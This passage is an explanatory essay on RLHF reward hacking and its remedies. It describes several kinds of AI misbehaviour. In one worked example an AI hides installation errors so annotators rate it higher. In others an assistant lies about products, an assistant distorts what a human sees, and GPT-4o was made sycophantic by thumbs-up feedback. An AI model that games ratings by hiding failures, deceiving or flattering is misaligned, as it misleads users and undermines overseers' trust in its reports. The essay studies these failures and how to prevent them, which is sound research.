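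Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A formula based on √(log M) explained about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gold reward reached. This is strong evidence that the benefits of more data diminish, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because log M without the square root fitted slightly better with the smallest reward model and noisy labels. The experiments involved no human raters and didn't train a policy. They only selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written. The researchers found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which a company could not do.

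### Keeping some uncertainty about the reward

The same theory shows why uncertainty helps. In the proof, the reward model scores each answer by its expected true reward, given the comparisons so far. An answer unlike any in the data gets the average score, because the comparisons provide no information about it. Any policy's learned reward then equals its true reward on average, so more optimisation may stop helping but doesn't hurt. The robot in the assistance game follows the same rule when it maximises the mean reward under its belief.

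This guarantee requires the right prior, which an ordinary reward model doesn't have. It may give an unfamiliar answer a very high score, as it did with the discount code. A common remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. If three models score the answer with the code at 0.64, 0.30 and 0.20, a cautious company uses the lowest score, and the clear answer ranks higher. But if all three learned from annotators who liked the codes, they may all make the same mistake.

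A method can also be too cautious, like the robot that avoided a pot of gold. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the learned reward as uncertain and warns that pessimistic methods can become too conservative. In its tests, a standard method that plans for the worst plausible reward reached a lower peak than PPO with no protection. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends both limiting how far the policy may move and changing the reward itself, because neither is enough alone. There are good theoretical reasons to keep uncertainty about the reward, but the experimental results depend heavily on how cautious the method is.

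### Asking again during training

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Once the language model starts inventing discount codes, annotators will see many of them, and some will try one and find that it doesn't work. The next reward model can learn from their choices.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that the final gold reward rises by b·d·log k if the company splits the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each. Going from one round to three adds about 1.1·b·d, and going from three to nine adds the same amount again. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

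*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in simulation. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the decrease began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable approach, although it limited how much the policy could improve. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for training each new reward model on all the human data collected so far.

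The evidence for collecting fresh feedback is more consistent than the evidence for pessimism. However, the simulated rater in the 2025 study was a gold reward model, which is correct by definition, whereas a human rater can be misled by the answers she is judging.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

The policy writes the answers that annotators compare, so it affects what they know when they send their next message. An annotator who can't tell that a discount code is fake will keep choosing the answer that includes one, and each round will make the mistake worse.

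Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when annotators see only part of what an AI did. In their model, the annotator looks at something like a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and makes a Boltzmann choice based on the reward she expects. Standard RLHF interprets her choice as if she had seen everything. With unlimited data, it trains the AI to do whatever looks best to her on average. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, comparing the AI with one that follows a truly optimal policy:

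- *Deceptive inflation*: the AI looks better to the annotator, and she overestimates its work by more.
- *Overjustification*: the annotator underestimates the AI's work by less, but the true reward is lower because the AI has spent too much on making a good impression.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour each week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes, but uses the whole hour to prove how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

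They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, an AI that maximises how good it looks but not the true reward must show at least one of the two failures, compared with a truly optimal AI that doesn't look the best.

In the paper's main example, an AI installs graphics drivers for a user, which is worth 1. It can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run on the graphics card. The total is 11 if this works and −4 if it fails. The AI can also suppress error messages. If it hides a failure this way, the total is −5, because the user minds a hidden failure more than a visible one.

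Suppose the log shows that the drivers were installed and nothing else. Either the AI stopped there or it hid a failure. If the annotator considers these equally likely, she values the log at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the AI's options compare as follows:

| What the AI does | True average reward | Average reward as the annotator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
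| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore teaches the AI to hide its errors, which is called deceptive inflation. The AI receives less reward when the log shows a failure than when it shows no output, unless the annotator is more than 5/6 sure that no output means a hidden failure.

Greater suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the annotator is 90 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure. The AI should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the annotator values this at −4.4. She values trying CUDA and logging any errors at its true worth, −2.5, so RLHF trains the AI to do that. The AI then makes an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing.

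One remedy is to give the learning algorithm a model of what the annotator could see and what she believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases, using her exact beliefs. The algorithm found the best policy in three, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons still left the reward ambiguous. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, so her choices can't show how she values each case. A real company also wouldn't know her beliefs exactly, so this is only a proof of concept. Showing annotators more of the work is a more direct remedy, but checking it takes more of their time.

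### When an AI might limit what the human sees

An AI in an assistance game earns the true reward, so it gains nothing by merely appearing to do well. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a similar installation task. The installation works half the time, and the human can then run an experiment worth 1 if it worked and −2 if it didn't. If she can't see the result, she expects an average of −0.5 from the experiment, so she doesn't run it. If the AI turns on error logging, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, which earns 0.5 on average, so the AI does best by revealing its errors.

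Even so, an AI that fully shares the human's goals will sometimes limit what she sees. One reason is that it knows something it can't tell her. Suppose she asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the AI knows which ones will work with her other software. If it can't send a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that whatever she picks will work. She learns less about which versions exist, but if she knows how the AI filters the list, she can tell which ones are compatible. If the AI can tell her which versions are compatible with no downside, it doesn't need to remove any.

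Another reason to distort what she sees is to learn what she prefers. In this example, she is choosing between two computers for a job, and the AI will later have to choose one for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, but both available machines are the ordinary kind, so her choice would reveal only a minor preference. The AI could learn the more important preference by making one of them appear to be a graphics machine and seeing which she picks, but it would be showing her a false choice. Emmons and colleagues prove that neither this deception nor the filtering is necessary if the human and the AI can talk freely in both directions, which would let the AI ask her what she prefers.

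A third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose that the human has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary would tell her which is better, while the full manual would also tell her by how much. If she makes a Boltzmann choice with β = 1, she chooses as follows:

- With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, so she picks it 98 per cent of the time and earns 3.93.
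- With the manual, she picks it 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9 per cent of the time when it is worth 7, so she earns 3.86 on average.

The AI therefore does slightly better by giving her the summary. She does worse with the manual only because the Boltzmann model makes her careless once she knows that little is at stake, not because the manual is long. This makes the example a weak reason to withhold information from real people.

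These results assume an AI that already has the right objective. They show that an AI can hide information without having bad aims, but a person who notices missing information usually can't tell whether the AI left it out for her benefit or for a better rating. Emmons and colleagues' results on communication suggest that, by default, the AI should tell her what it has left out and why. The researchers note that in practice this takes up her time, and that she may not always understand the explanation.

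### An update that pleased its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, with a version that had learned from users' approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and gave users an earlier version.

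Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI said its changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal. It said attempts to make better use of memory and newer data may also have contributed, according to *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*. In its first account, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

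*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it after users in a trial rated it well. Those ratings were the same kind of message as the thumbs-up data, so they couldn't show what was wrong with that data.

This is strong evidence that the problem can occur in a widely used product, and OpenAI's explanation fits the theory. But several things changed at once, and the published explanation doesn't separate their effects, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised to change the model's training and standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy.

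### Judging after the consequences

A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of an answer before she has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this gives the AI an incentive to make people too optimistic. They propose asking for the judgement once the person knows what happened.

They tested it with a shopping assistant. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant can see the details of the three products available. Her true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that doesn't meet her requirement. If the product meets it, her utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, if she pays £1,000 when the cheapest suitable television was £800, her utility is 0.8.

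Suppose a customer wants 8K resolution, but none of the three products on offer has it. An honest assistant tells her this, and she buys nothing. A dishonest one says that two of them have it, so she buys one and gives the assistant a high rating. In hindsight simulation, a language model predicts what she would do and how it would turn out, and the rater sees this outcome before judging the conversation. The prediction doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed about the products, so lying can't make the predicted outcome look better, even if the prediction is sometimes wrong.

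Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task, with Llama-3.1-70B playing both the customer and the rater. When they trained the small model Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while average utility fell below zero, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. When they trained it on hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility both rose, and utility ended above zero, even when the rater saw only part of the outcome. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice. In a study with human participants, training on hindsight ratings also improved participants' satisfaction and the outcomes of their choices.

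The effects carried over to unrelated tests. After training only on shopping conversations, the model trained with hindsight did better on tests of truthfulness, and the one trained on immediate ratings did worse than the original model.

The evidence for delayed judgement, some of it from real people, is therefore better than the evidence for Lang and colleagues' remedy. But the experiments used small models, and most outcomes were easy to simulate because the product details were in a table. It would be much harder to simulate the kind of harm OpenAI described, such as what happens to someone after months of conversations in which ChatGPT encourages her anger.

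### Raters who exaggerate

An AI can distort what honest raters report, but raters can also distort their own messages if they know how a company will combine them.

Suppose two annotators repeatedly compare the short and long answers about the airport. Ana slightly prefers the short answer and, answering sincerely, picks it 60 per cent of the time. Ben prefers the long answer more strongly and picks the short one 30 per cent of the time. Together they pick the short answer 45 per cent of the time. If the language model initially gives both answers equally often, then after fine-tuning with β = 0.1 it gives the short one only 12 per cent of the time.

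If Ana instead picks the short answer every time, its share rises to 65 per cent and the fine-tuned model gives it 99.8 per cent of the time. The reward model can't distinguish her exaggerated mild preference from a strong one. Ben can respond by always picking the long answer, which brings the share to 50 per cent. The comparisons no longer show that he cared more than she did.

A median is harder to manipulate than an average. Suppose five people rate how detailed an answer should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8. The average is 4.4, and the person who wants 8 can raise it to 4.8 by reporting 10. The median is 4 whether she reports 8 or 10. She could change it only by reporting less than 4, which would move it further from what she wants, so she has no reason to lie.

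But a median ignores how much people care, so it would still leave out the Pell Grant.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this conflict is general. A method is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Existing RLHF methods are not strategy-proof, and a single strategic rater out of k can be enough to produce a substantially misaligned policy. However, any strategy-proof method must perform k times worse than the best policy. The paper's algorithm combines a median with pessimistic estimates and is only approximately strategy-proof. If the data cover enough of the possible answers, its policy approaches the best one as the numbers of people and comparisons grow.

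These results show what raters could gain by exaggerating, but not how often they do it. Paid annotators may have little reason to care how a chatbot answers strangers. Users who press a thumbs-up button have more reason to care, since they will talk to the model their feedback helps train.
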